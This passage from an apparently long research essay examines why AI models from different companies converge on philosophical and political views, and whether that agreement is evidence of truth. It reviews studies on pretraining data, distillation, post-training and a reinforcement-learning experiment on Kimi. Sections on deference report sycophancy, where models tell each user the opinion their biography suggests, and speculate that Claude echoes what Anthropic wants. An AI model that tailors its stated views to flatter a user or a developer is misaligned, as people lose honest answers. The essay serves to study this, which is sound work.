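Models also write alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used software to score how similar the replies were in meaning. Average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues suggested shared data pipelines or text generated by other models as possible reasons, but tested neither.

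*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that Jiang and colleagues used a weak baseline, comparing replies to the same request with replies to unrelated requests, which have a similarity score of only about 0.11. Two replies to one request share a subject and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, and these still scored about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 per cent of them passed 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used for convergence. Reply pairs in general passed it two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity.

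Neither team collected replies from people. In the newer test, 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of them compared it to a river. That comparison is a cliché that many people might choose too, so the agreement may not be specific to AI models.

### Overlapping pretraining text

If companies pretrain on much the same text, their models will learn the same mixture of opinions. Agreement should then already exist in base models, before post-training, and should follow whichever opinion is more common in the text.

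Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tested both predictions on politics. They sampled hundreds of thousands of documents from the non-overlapping pretraining collections of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. The researchers then measured how far the documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state. The collections' positions correlated at 0.96 on average. The models could therefore learn the same lean from different documents, because different samples of the English-language internet carry similar opinions.

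The models also responded to 239 political statements, each worded in 72 ways. Their positions correlated at 0.88 on average with those in their own training data. Most base models already leaned the same way as the post-trained ones, though more weakly.

Each of these correlations rests on only eight policies, and Pythia's was too uncertain to count. A larger problem is that the collections closely resemble one another. Falcon's answers would probably match OLMo's documents almost as well as its own, so the correlation is weak evidence that a model got its position from its particular text. Ceron and colleagues say the link is an association and does not show that changing the data would change the model.

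The same mechanism could explain why models take one box in Newcomb's problem. LessWrong's users, who mostly favour one box, have written about the problem for years. If this explanation is right, a base model trained on these discussions should lean toward one box when it continues a passage about the problem. The lean should be weaker in languages with few such discussions. Han and Liu found a similar pattern in answers to the World Values Survey, which clustered by language more than by model. Counting one-boxing and two-boxing passages in an open collection of training text, as Ceron and colleagues did for policies, would show whether the text favours one box.

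Forum commenters have speculated that Anthropic trains more on LessWrong, or on writing influenced by it, than other companies do. That could explain why the link between capability and rejecting causal decision theory (CDT) is much stronger among Anthropic's models than among OpenAI's. Outsiders cannot check this because companies don't publish the details of their training data.

Pretraining alone does not explain how strongly models agree or why agreement would rise with capability. A model that exactly reproduced the mix of views on LessWrong would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem about one time in ten, whereas many current models seem to take one box almost every time. Weak and strong models also train on similar text, so explaining a trend with capability requires a further assumption, for example that only strong models learn specialised discussions well enough to repeat their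 conclusions.

### Distillation and text written by models

Distillation can also happen by accident, because websites and public collections of conversations now contain many chatbot replies. If copying were the main cause of agreement, models should share one another's oddities as well as their sensible answers, and the copies should appear after the original.

The closest evidence comes from *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025). They applied supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example replies, to base models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. One set of examples, WildChat, came from real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The other, Alpaca, consisted of tasks and replies that a language model generated. Before, during and after training, the models answered 550 questions on 11 contested topics,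 and GPT-4o classified each reply as supporting, opposing or neutral.

Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral replies on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca raised that share by one point and support for immigration by 15 points. The Qwen model the researchers also tested moved in the same directions. Two companies' models therefore became more alike when they learned from the same chatbot's conversations, and the choice of examples determined which answer they shared. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat produced neutrality because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral, refusal-like replies.

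The experiment used small models and public data, so it shows that copying can work but not that rival companies do it. One commenter on the DTBench results guessed that Chinese developers distil from Claude, and that their models indirectly inherit LessWrong's opinions. One-boxing is a poor test of that guess because a model could learn it in many ways. It would be a better sign of copying if a rival model soon gave the same unusual answer as Claude Opus 4.7, which chose the equivalent of giving up smoking in a disguised version of the smoking lesion problem.

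### Training toward a similar assistant

Most AI companies want a helpful, polite and careful assistant. A model that learns to play one may also learn to give the opinions such a character would hold, including opinions its developer never considered.

Perez and colleagues looked for this effect in 2022, in a collaboration between Anthropic, the data company Surge AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Astral Codex Ten's *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?* describes the method. They had a language model write large sets of statements that, for example, a liberal or a Buddhist would agree with, and had people check a sample. They tested models of seven sizes on these statements, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They also varied the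 amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its replies.

With more training, the models endorsed almost every opinion more often, including opposing ones such as liberal and conservative, Christian and atheist, and utilitarian and deontological views. But the increases were uneven, and RLHF moved the models to the left overall, toward Eastern religions over Abrahamic ones, and toward virtue ethics over utilitarianism. Size seemed mostly to make models respond faster to training, but that finding is shaky because the blogger read it from a graph he suspected the paper had mislabelled.

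People had rewarded the models for being helpful, without setting out to reward Buddhism. The blogger guesses that the models learned to answer as a nice, helpful person would, and relied on stereotypes about which groups are nice. This fits the choice of virtue ethics by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in January 2025. It fits less well with the atheism that every model stated in the same test, since the 2022 models had, if anything, moved slightly toward religion. The 2022 models also had not been trained to avoid harm, so they were not finished assistants like the ones people use now.

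Later researchers agree that post-training changes models' opinions, but disagree about how much political lean models have before it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises work by Faulborn and colleagues, who found base models fairly neutral and post-trained ones more left-leaning on economic and cultural questions. Ceron and colleagues found the lean already present in most base models. Both findings can be right, because base models answer inconsistently, which makes a real lean look weak. Ceron and colleagues also found that OLMo 3's post-training data had less political content than its pretraining data but was more one-sided. In the supervised fine-tuning examples, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one.

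Post-training also teaches models to avoid taking sides. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compared how base and post-trained models judged politicians' social media posts. From base to post-trained, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1 to 22.1 per cent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 per cent for Llama, and from 5.1 to 16.2 per cent for Qwen. Because these three companies' models all shifted the same way, a survey that counted neutrality as a position would record some of the shift as growing agreement.

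#### How a slight preference becomes near-unanimity

Post-training can turn a mild lean into an almost fixed answer. Standard methods reward preferred replies and penalise a model for moving too far from where it started. For two possible answers, the ideal result of such training is:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × reward gap)

Here the reward gap is how much more reward one answer earns than the other, and β is larger when the penalty for moving away from the base model is weaker. Suppose one company's base model takes one box 45 per cent of the time and another's 60 per cent, and at both companies one-boxing replies earn 0.1 more reward than two-boxing ones. With β at 50, training multiplies the odds of one-boxing by e⁵, or about 148. The models then take one box 99.2 and 99.6 per cent of the time, and the difference shrinks from 15 points to less than one. If the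 second company's raters had instead preferred two-boxing by the same amount, its model would take one box only 1 per cent of the time. Similar training therefore produces agreement only when companies reward the same answer.

Raters might favour one-boxing because it sounds more thoughtful and cooperative than taking the extra thousand dollars, but this is speculation.

Experiments confirm that the effects of training a model on one side of a question spread beyond the examples used. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions that divide people along six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. Each version learned to favour one end of one dimension. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models chose the trained side on nearly all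 held-out questions, even those about work and family, which the training had left out entirely. They also moved toward the trained side when answering in their own words, although the training had used only multiple-choice questions.

The models also became worse at arguing the other side on request. In most of these failures, the model also failed to recognise which answer expressed the requested view. Further training on that recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the new default. Strong training may therefore make a model worse at representing a view it used to present well. Dierking and colleagues note that real post-training combines many aims, so their results do not describe the models people use.

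The stage of post-training matters too. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning set their models' opinions and that the preference training after it generally changed them little. There were exceptions: one preference method raised support for action on climate change by 27 percentage points, and another raised it by 20. They think the changes were generally small because the preferred and rejected replies in common datasets express nearly the same values, so the model learns little about opinions from them. When they built a dataset in which the two replies clearly differed in values, preference training could change the models' positions, and the changes depended on the method.

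Training on an unrelated topic can change the opinions a model expresses. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports an attempt to shift models toward a region's politics by training them to prefer its sports teams. The coastal and southern versions gave similar political answers, so the attempt failed, but both differed from the original model on many questions. The models may simply have learned to express opinions where they had previously declined, and some of their new answers were incoherent, so a change in answers does not necessarily show a change in position.

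### Deference

A model might also give the answer it associates with an authority, whether that is the philosophical profession, the user or the developer. Each would produce a different pattern of answers.

Deference to philosophers should make models choose the profession's most popular answer. That fits the 24 questions on which the four American models agreed in January 2025, but not Newcomb's problem, where most models choose one box although most specialists choose two. Telling Claude Fable 5 to ignore philosophers can change its answer from two boxes to one, so in that model deference seems to work against the general trend toward one-boxing. Deference is a much better explanation of why models all choose atheism or compatibilism.

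Deference to users should make answers vary between conversations, reducing agreement when users disagree. Perez and colleagues gave models invented biographies of liberal and conservative users and asked for political opinions. According to Astral Codex Ten, models above roughly 10 billion parameters increasingly gave each user the answer their biography suggested, and the amount of RLHF made little difference.

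Research on models' internal workings also suggests that this tendency begins before post-training. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares attention heads, the components that move information between words, in the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training more than doubled the effect of the ten strongest heads that carry a user's stated opinion, from 0.051 in the base version to 0.116, but hardly changed the effect of those that retrieve the answer. Deferring to users could make models agree on a survey only if they respond to a question with no stated opinion as if the same sort of person had asked it, and nobody seems to have tested whether they do.

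If models defer to their developers, models from the same company should agree with each other more than with models from other companies. Some values do fit this pattern, such as the priority that Claude models give to ethical responsibility. A researcher has suggested that Claude's rejection of causal decision theory (CDT) reflects a guess about what Anthropic wants. PhilBench's instruction mentions philosophers and not Anthropic, so its results do not test this idea. Researchers could test it directly by telling Claude in half the runs that Anthropic favours CDT, and in the other half that it favours a rival theory, then checking whether Claude's answers match what it was told.

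### Reinforcement learning

Because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned a high reward, companies that train on similar tasks could give their models similar dispositions that no company intended.

Theory predicts that such training will move learners toward CDT. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that a common type of reinforcement learner, if it explores enough, can settle only on behaviour that CDT would recommend. Their proof covers cases where rewards depend on how the learner generally acts as well as on the act it chose, as when someone predicts its behaviour. Language models learn differently, so it was an open question whether the result applied to them.

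#### The Kimi experiment

In August 2026, researchers tested the question by training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 on versions of the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which Kimi plays against a copy that has received the same instructions. As before, each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other loses 1. CDT recommends defecting, and evidential decision theory (EDT) usually recommends cooperating.

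The prompts disguised the game, for example as two vendors who must each decide whether to hold or cut a price, and avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "decision theory". Kimi generally recognised the game anyway. The researchers generated 16 attempts at each prompt and scored each attempt by the average points it would earn against the other 15. The reward was that score minus the group's average.

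Suppose 8 of the 16 attempts cooperate. A cooperator faces 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, so it scores (7 × 1 + 8 × −1) / 15, or about −0.07. A defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors and scores (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15, or about 1.07. The group average is 0.5, so each cooperator receives a reward of about −0.57 and each defector about 0.57. The same calculation for other groups gives:

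| Cooperators among 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average | Cooperator's reward | Defector's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 | −0.07 | 1.06 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 | −0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 | −1.06 | 0.07 |

In any mixed group, training strengthens defection and weakens cooperation, even though the group average is 1 when everyone cooperates and 0 when everyone defects. If all 16 attempts make the same choice, every reward is zero and nothing changes. Training never rewards mutual cooperation because each attempt is measured only against its own group.

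Training took 70 steps with 32 different prompts, for a total of nearly 36,000 attempts. When the researchers then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this favourable to CDT would occur about once in 190,000 tries. The net shift to CDT was about 32 per cent of the answers that had agreed only with EDT.

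The change extended beyond situations like those in the training. Only 3 of the 24 answers concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors or several parties, and three were abstract. Kimi still answered just under 90 per cent of the capability questions correctly, so confusion about what each theory recommends probably doesn't explain the change.

This kind of training contained no philosophical argument, and a few days of it would be trivial for a large developer. Training for something else can therefore substantially change a model's stated position on an abstract question as a side effect. The change can also be limited, as about two-thirds of the answers that had agreed only with EDT did not switch to CDT.

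Kimi's remaining answers also depended on whose opinion the question mentioned. Before training, it called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in 0 of 20 attempts, and afterwards in 18 of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it said no in all 20 attempts both before and after training. Its written reasoning seemed to lead it to agree with the forum. Either deference to the forum or the familiar arguments associated with its name offset the effect of the training.

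The researchers showed only that the effect is possible, in a simple setting they designed to make it easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly. They say other multi-agent training, which companies may do much more of, could create similar pressure, though it would probably be weaker and less consistent. They add that training aimed at a preferred decision theory might easily cancel the effect, and they have no good estimate of the effect's size in ordinary training.

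Kimi may have learned to defect, which is a defensible answer to the game, and then associated defection with CDT, the theory most often linked with it. If a model already knows exactly how likely it is to cooperate, its own choice gives it no new evidence about its copy, so EDT recommends defecting as well. A commenter who prefers functional decision theory thought that theory should probably also recommend defecting in this setting. Kimi's stated position would still have changed, but through association rather than argument.

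Reinforcement learning of this kind cannot explain the actual trend, since stronger models have moved away from CDT. A commenter on the DTBench results guessed that training with several agents drives that trend too, and noted that most such training they knew of is not adversarial. The guess is coherent, because agents working toward a shared goal do better when they cooperate. No experiment on a released model supports it yet.

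### Separating the causes

A tester could check several of these causes at once with OLMo 3, because its developers have published its training data and versions of the model from different stages of training. The tester could put DTBench's attitude questions and the PhilPapers Survey to each version. A lean toward one-boxing in the base model would point to pretraining, and the tester could search the pretraining text for its source. A lean that appeared only after supervised fine-tuning would point to the example replies, and the tester could check whether another company's model had written them. If the lean appeared only in the last stage, reinforcement learning would be the most likely cause.

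However, the version that Ceron and colleagues studied has 7 billion parameters and may be too small to understand Newcomb-like problems well. It might never show a leaning that appears only in much stronger models. Only the developers of leading models could repeat the test on them, since outsiders have neither the early versions nor the data.

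## Deciding whether agreement is evidence of truth

Models can give the same answer to a philosophical question because that answer is true, but also because of shared training text, distillation or similar post-training. If leading models converged on an answer as they improved, anyone deciding whether to believe it would want to know which of these causes produced the agreement.

### The argument from convergence

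Suppose several surveyors measure a mountain from different sides with different instruments. If their results get closer together as the instruments improve, the best explanation is that they are closing in on the true height. The argument that agreement among AI models is evidence of truth works in the same way. It has four premises:

- The question has a true answer.
- Models get better at reasoning about such questions as they become more capable.
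- Models from different developers start from different places, so their mistakes point in different directions.
- Their answers draw together as capability rises.

If all four premises are true, models' mistakes will differ while the correct answer stays the same, so an answer they converge on is probably correct. The last premise has some support for Newcomb-like problems and little for other questions. A trend in models' answers cannot establish the other three.

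How the agreement came about also matters. Philosophy Talk's *Truth and Progress in Philosophy* argues that converging opinion is evidence of progress only if people reached it by methods that give them an objective grip on the world. It notes that most philosophers now think everything is physical, although no crucial experiment led them there. The models that all chose physicalism in January 2025 also did so without running experiments.

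### How many independent opinions there are

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out conditions under which a group is more reliable than its members. His theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has the same chance of being right, which is better than one half. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

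Unanimous agreement is even stronger evidence. If ten independent models each answer a question with two possible answers correctly 60 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6¹⁰ and the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.4¹⁰. The first is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times the second. Someone who initially thought both answers equally likely should put the odds at about 58 to 1 that the shared answer is true.

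The calculation fails if the models tend to be right and wrong together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, this can happen even if voters don't influence one another. Jurors who vote in secret have heard the same witnesses, and if a witness lied convincingly, many jurors will make the same mistake. Two AI companies with no contact could likewise train their models on the same misleading essays.

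A standard formula from statistics gives the size of the effect. The average of n equally reliable measurements, every pair of which has a correlation of r, is only as precise as the average of a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For ten models with a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6. The odds that their unanimous answer is right are 1.5 raised to the power of 1.6, or about 1.9 to 1, which is a probability of about 65 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for one model. The table repeats the calculation for other correlations.

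| Correlation between models | Effective number out of ten | Odds that a unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 58 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.4 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 to 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between models removes most of the value of unanimity. Adding more models helps little, because the effective number of independent models cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 1.7.

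These figures are approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the strength of a unanimous vote. The exact odds depend on how the correlation arises. If all ten models copied a single source on 60 per cent of questions and answered separately on the rest, the correlation would also be 0.6, but the odds would be only about 1.5 to 1, no better than one model's. Other arrangements with the same correlation give a little over 2 to 1. All of these are far below 58 to 1.

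The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption, because nobody can measure how often models are wrong together on questions whose answers nobody knows. The closest measured figure is a correlation of about 0.65 between models' deviations from human ratings of résumés, and the method of that study inflates the figure.

If more capable models share more of their mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests, their agreement can become weaker evidence even as each model becomes more accurate. Suppose ten older models are each right 60 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.2, and ten newer ones are each right 70 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.6. By the same approximation, the odds that a unanimous answer is right are 4.3 to 1 for the older models and 3.8 to 1 for the newer ones.

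#### When the shared evidence misleads

One way to defend the independence assumption in Condorcet's theorem is to take the jurors' shared evidence as given. Once we know what the witnesses told the jury, one juror's mistake tells us little more about another's, so independence becomes plausible again. But the theorem also requires each juror to be competent, meaning right more often than not, which will be false if the witnesses are misleading. Taking more of the shared evidence as given makes independence more plausible and competence less so, which the encyclopedia calls a fundamental tension.

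Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who describe independence as "notoriously violated", proved a theorem with weaker assumptions. Jurors may do worse than chance on some cases, provided that they do better than chance at least as often and by as much. The conclusion is also weaker, that large groups are better than small ones but still fallible.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the text models learn from is a good guide on three-quarters of philosophical questions and misleading on the rest. Each model has a 70 per cent chance of being right on the first group and a 30 per cent chance on the second, so it is right 60 per cent of the time overall. The majority view of a very large number of models would be right 75 per cent of the time, and adding more models could not improve on that. If ten out of ten models agree, the odds that they are right are about 3 to 1. The correlation between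 models here is only 0.125, for which the effective-number formula gives odds of nearly 7 to 1, so the formula can also overstate how strongly agreement supports a view.

### Whether better reasoners agree in philosophy

The history of philosophy gives little support to the idea that able thinkers eventually agree. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have converged on the truth about their field's big questions far less than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, only one answer drew more than 80 per cent support, the view that there is an external world and that scepticism about it is mistaken. On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading answer had less than 60 per cent. Chalmers also notes that about ten of the 23 problems David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 now have universally accepted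 solutions, while none of the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) does.

Chalmers thinks the immediate reason philosophers don't reach consensus is that an argument for a strong philosophical conclusion almost always has a premise that an opponent can deny without looking foolish, whereas a mathematical proof starts from axioms that hardly anyone denies. Philosophical arguments therefore tend to make disagreement more sophisticated instead of resolving it. He considers seven deeper explanations, including that questions with decisive methods leave philosophy and become sciences, that the two sides use words differently, and that evolution did not equip people for philosophy. He thinks each may be partly right but that together they don't fully explain the lack of consensus.

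Chalmers also observes that the most able philosophers disagree about as much as the rest, which counts against the premise that skill brings agreement. Models could still differ from people. Peter van Inwagen and Colin McGinn have suggested that humans are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions. Chalmers considers this undecided but notes that if they are right, artificial beings more intelligent than people might eventually answer them. Growing agreement among models could then be an early sign of success.

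If Chalmers is right that philosophers disagree because they find different premises plausible, then thinkers who find the same premises plausible should agree, whether or not those premises are true. Models that learned from similar text probably find similar premises plausible, which could explain their agreement. For example, models that all gave more weight to one-boxers' winnings than to the fact that the boxes are already filled would all take one box in Newcomb's problem, without having found an argument that specialists had missed.

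On Newcomb's problem, most strong models take one box and most specialists take both. Weighing the specialists against the models raises what Coliva (2024), in *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement*, calls the problem of peer disagreement, which is whether disagreement with an equally good judge rationally requires a person to suspend belief. Both groups contain fewer independent opinions than members. Chalmers says, for example, that the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact was unpopular among philosophers for decades partly because its critic W. V. Quine held a powerful position in the profession and influenced graduate students. Specialists in decision theory who learned from the same textbooks may have similar blind spots.

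### Moral agreement and its origins

The British philosopher Derek Parfit hoped that people's ethical views would converge. He argued that the best versions of three rival traditions, Kantian ethics, social contract theory and consequentialism, support the same principles. He also thought that people would largely agree about morality if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. Convergence mattered to him because if people still disagreed deeply under those conditions, it would be hard to believe that anyone can recognise moral truths.

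Capable models may resemble Parfit's ideal thinkers in some ways, since they know many facts, can go through arguments at length, and have no inheritance or reputation to protect. But post-training may distort their judgements as self-interest distorts a person's. If several companies' raters reward the same answers, it will distort their models' judgements in the same direction.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that agreement among people is suspect for a similar reason. People in most cultures think that they have reason to protect their own lives, that they owe more to their children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Natural selection would have favoured creatures with these tendencies, since a creature that saw danger as a reason to seek something out would have left few descendants. Street also points out that chimpanzees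 seem to respond similarly, for example by favouring others that have groomed them.

According to Street, this is a problem for realists. A realist could say that evolution had nothing to do with the moral truth, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolved judgements were mostly right, and people should doubt nearly all of them. Or a realist could say that evolution favoured ancestors who could grasp the moral truth. Street considers that bad science, because these judgements help a creature survive and reproduce whether or not they are true. She concedes that her premises about evolution are partly speculative.

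Training shapes models' opinions somewhat as evolution shaped people's. Rewarding replies that raters like strengthens the opinions they express, true or not, so a realist faces the same choice about models' agreement. It is more plausible that training tracks the truth than that evolution does, because training text contains moral arguments as well as moral reactions, and some raters presumably prefer good reasoning. But then the models' agreement would rest largely on reasoning that people had already done, and it would carry over whatever influence evolution had on the people who wrote the text.

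Some realists answer the dilemma case by case. Either pain is bad, and evolution happened to lead people toward the truth about it, or it isn't, and people are deeply mistaken, which realists already had to admit was possible. They argue that a belief's origin therefore adds nothing to the ordinary worry that it might be false. This reply may protect a realist's confidence in a judgement made on other grounds, but it doesn't make agreement new evidence, since people shaped alike by evolution, or models shaped alike by training, would agree whether or not the judgement was true.

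### Questions with no true answer

Jury theorems require one answer to be correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. If a question has no correct answer, ten models that agree on one cannot be right, however independent they are.

Their agreement could still be informative, depending on why there is no independent truth:

- If moral truth depends on people's attitudes, as constructivists think, models might agree because they have learned what most people value, or would value after reflection. That would be evidence about morality, but only to the extent that the training text represents everyone. The cultural map on which most models were more secular than the average person suggests that it doesn't.
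- If moral statements express attitudes, as expressivists think, agreement shows that the models' replies express similar attitudes. This can help to predict how they will behave.
- If the dispute is partly about words, agreement may show only that models use the words alike. Chalmers thinks debates about free will have a large verbal element. Models that all accept compatibilism may be using "free will" in the sense most common in their training text.

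Agreement can also have practical effects without any truth behind it, as when copies of a model all cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

Convergence might be evidence that an objective truth exists. Chalmers considers the suggestion that objective truth draws opinions together, and that without it they have no reason to converge. If so, strong convergence among thinkers with very different backgrounds would count against anti-realism. This inference is weak for language models, because their shared training also pushes them toward the same opinions.

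### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) seems to supply what the argument from convergence needs. It proposes that as networks grow and learn more varied tasks, their representations move toward a common statistical model of reality. A network that learns from photographs and another that learns from text receive different evidence, but the same underlying reality produces both photographs and sentences. If the hypothesis is right, every network that performs well would eventually represent the world in the same way, because the world is that way.

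If this is right, the world, as well as shared training text, may explain part of the models' agreement. Three kinds of reply affect how far this idea applies to philosophy.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) is sympathetic to the convergence hypothesis but argues that the main cause of convergence is the variety of tasks. According to the paper, networks arrive at a shared representation that matches reality when their tasks together cover the structure behind the data. This is plausible for everyday objects, since apples appear in recipes, stories and biology textbooks, and a model that misrepresents them will make mistakes. But few training tasks penalise a model for being wrong about free will, so there may not be the same pressure towards accuracy on questions where philosophers disagree.

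Researchers have also disputed how much converges. After the correction described in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, models agreed mainly on which items lie close together. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* found that models also come to agree on the broad pattern of relations across a whole set of items, but much less on exact distances. For philosophical questions, this would mean that models agree about how the positions relate, for instance that compatibilism is closer to physicalism than to theism, but differ in how much weight they give each one.

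The remaining reply, from *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), accepts that the representations are similar but objects to inferring a single reality behind them. A more modest reading is that AI systems converge on a statistical model of whatever produced their data. Apples helped produce both photographs of apples and sentences about them. People and their opinions produced the sentences about whether moral facts exist, and nobody knows whether moral facts had any part in producing them. An AI system could therefore have a perfect statistical model of what people write about ethics without having learned whether any of it is true.

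Similar representations also do not imply similar stated positions. Two models could represent compatibilism and its rivals in exactly the same way, and post-training could still lead one to endorse compatibilism and the other to decline to answer.

### Tests that separate truth from shared training

Both explanations predict that strong models will agree, so researchers need tests on which the two make different predictions. The table lists four candidates.

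| Test | Prediction if models are tracking the truth | Prediction if shared training explains the agreement | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does general capability predict attitudes once understanding of the case is held fixed? | Yes | Yes if stronger models absorb or receive more of the shared influence, otherwise no | Yes, on DTBench, and capability still predicted attitudes |
| Do better judges of arguments agree more than equally capable models that judge worse? | Yes | No | The scores exist, but the index that publishes them leaves attitudes out |
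| Does agreement survive counter-arguments? | Yes, except where the arguments are good | Agreement breaks down, or survives whatever the quality of the argument | Only for models taken one at a time |
| Do models that learned from different or older text agree? | Yes, if they are capable enough | Answers follow the text | Partly, on political and cultural values |

#### Holding understanding fixed

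Strong models might reject causal decision theory (CDT) more often than weak ones even if all models have the same mild lean toward evidential decision theory (EDT). Perhaps only the strong models understand the cases well enough to work out which answer EDT recommends, while the weak models' mistakes hide their lean.

The DTBench paper tested this by using capability questions and attitude questions about the same scenarios. It used logistic regression, a method that estimates how several factors change the odds of an outcome, to predict whether a model's attitude in a scenario matched EDT or CDT. The factors were the model's score on the capability questions for that scenario and its general capability. If better understanding of each scenario fully explained the attitudes, general capability would add nothing once the scenario score was included, but it still predicted them.

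This is evidence against the idea that stronger models are only better at acting on a fixed leaning. It doesn't show whether stronger models are noticing a flaw in CDT or have absorbed more of the online writing that criticises it. The control is imperfect because a few questions measure understanding of a scenario only roughly. A model that guesses gets about 40 per cent of DTBench's capability questions right, so it would get both of two questions right 16 per cent of the time without understanding the scenario. General capability may therefore reflect some of the understanding that the scenario score missed.

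#### Better judges of arguments

If models agree because they reason well, the models that are best at telling good arguments from bad should agree with each other most. Testing this requires a measure of that skill. Redwood Research built one called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which is the largest component of the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

In the LMCA dataset, experts rate the quality of arguments rather than the truth of philosophical conclusions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, reason that people can often agree about how good an argument is when they disagree about its conclusion. For example, nobody knows whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, but its supporters and critics can both recognise a serious objection to it. Each item pairs a text defending a position with an argument against it, and experts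 rate the argument from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target is to the position, how strong it is, whether its claims are correct and how good it is overall.

One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A poor objection is that the premise about what Dahlia believes already contains an "ought". That premise only reports a belief, and three experts gave the objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A good objection is that calling all of Dahlia's beliefs true amounts to a moral claim when some of those beliefs are moral. The experts rated this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

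The current version has 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments and 2,140 expert ratings. Epoch AI describes the score as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, the creators expect even an ideal judge to score only about 85. Cooper and colleagues reported in August 2026 that the best models were still well below that ceiling, and loosely estimated that the test would start to saturate about a year later.

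Expert agreement matters for the approach, and Cooper and colleagues checked it with 52 arguments. Between four and six people rated each argument separately, then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. The raters' error, measured against the group's final average, was 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. The error for GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.169. Three large disagreements remained, one of them about whether an example was intuitively convincing. In another case, people who held opposite views about a conclusion still largely agreed on the strength of the argument. That supports the claim that judging arguments is less subjective than judging conclusions, although the raters were colleagues who may share assumptions.

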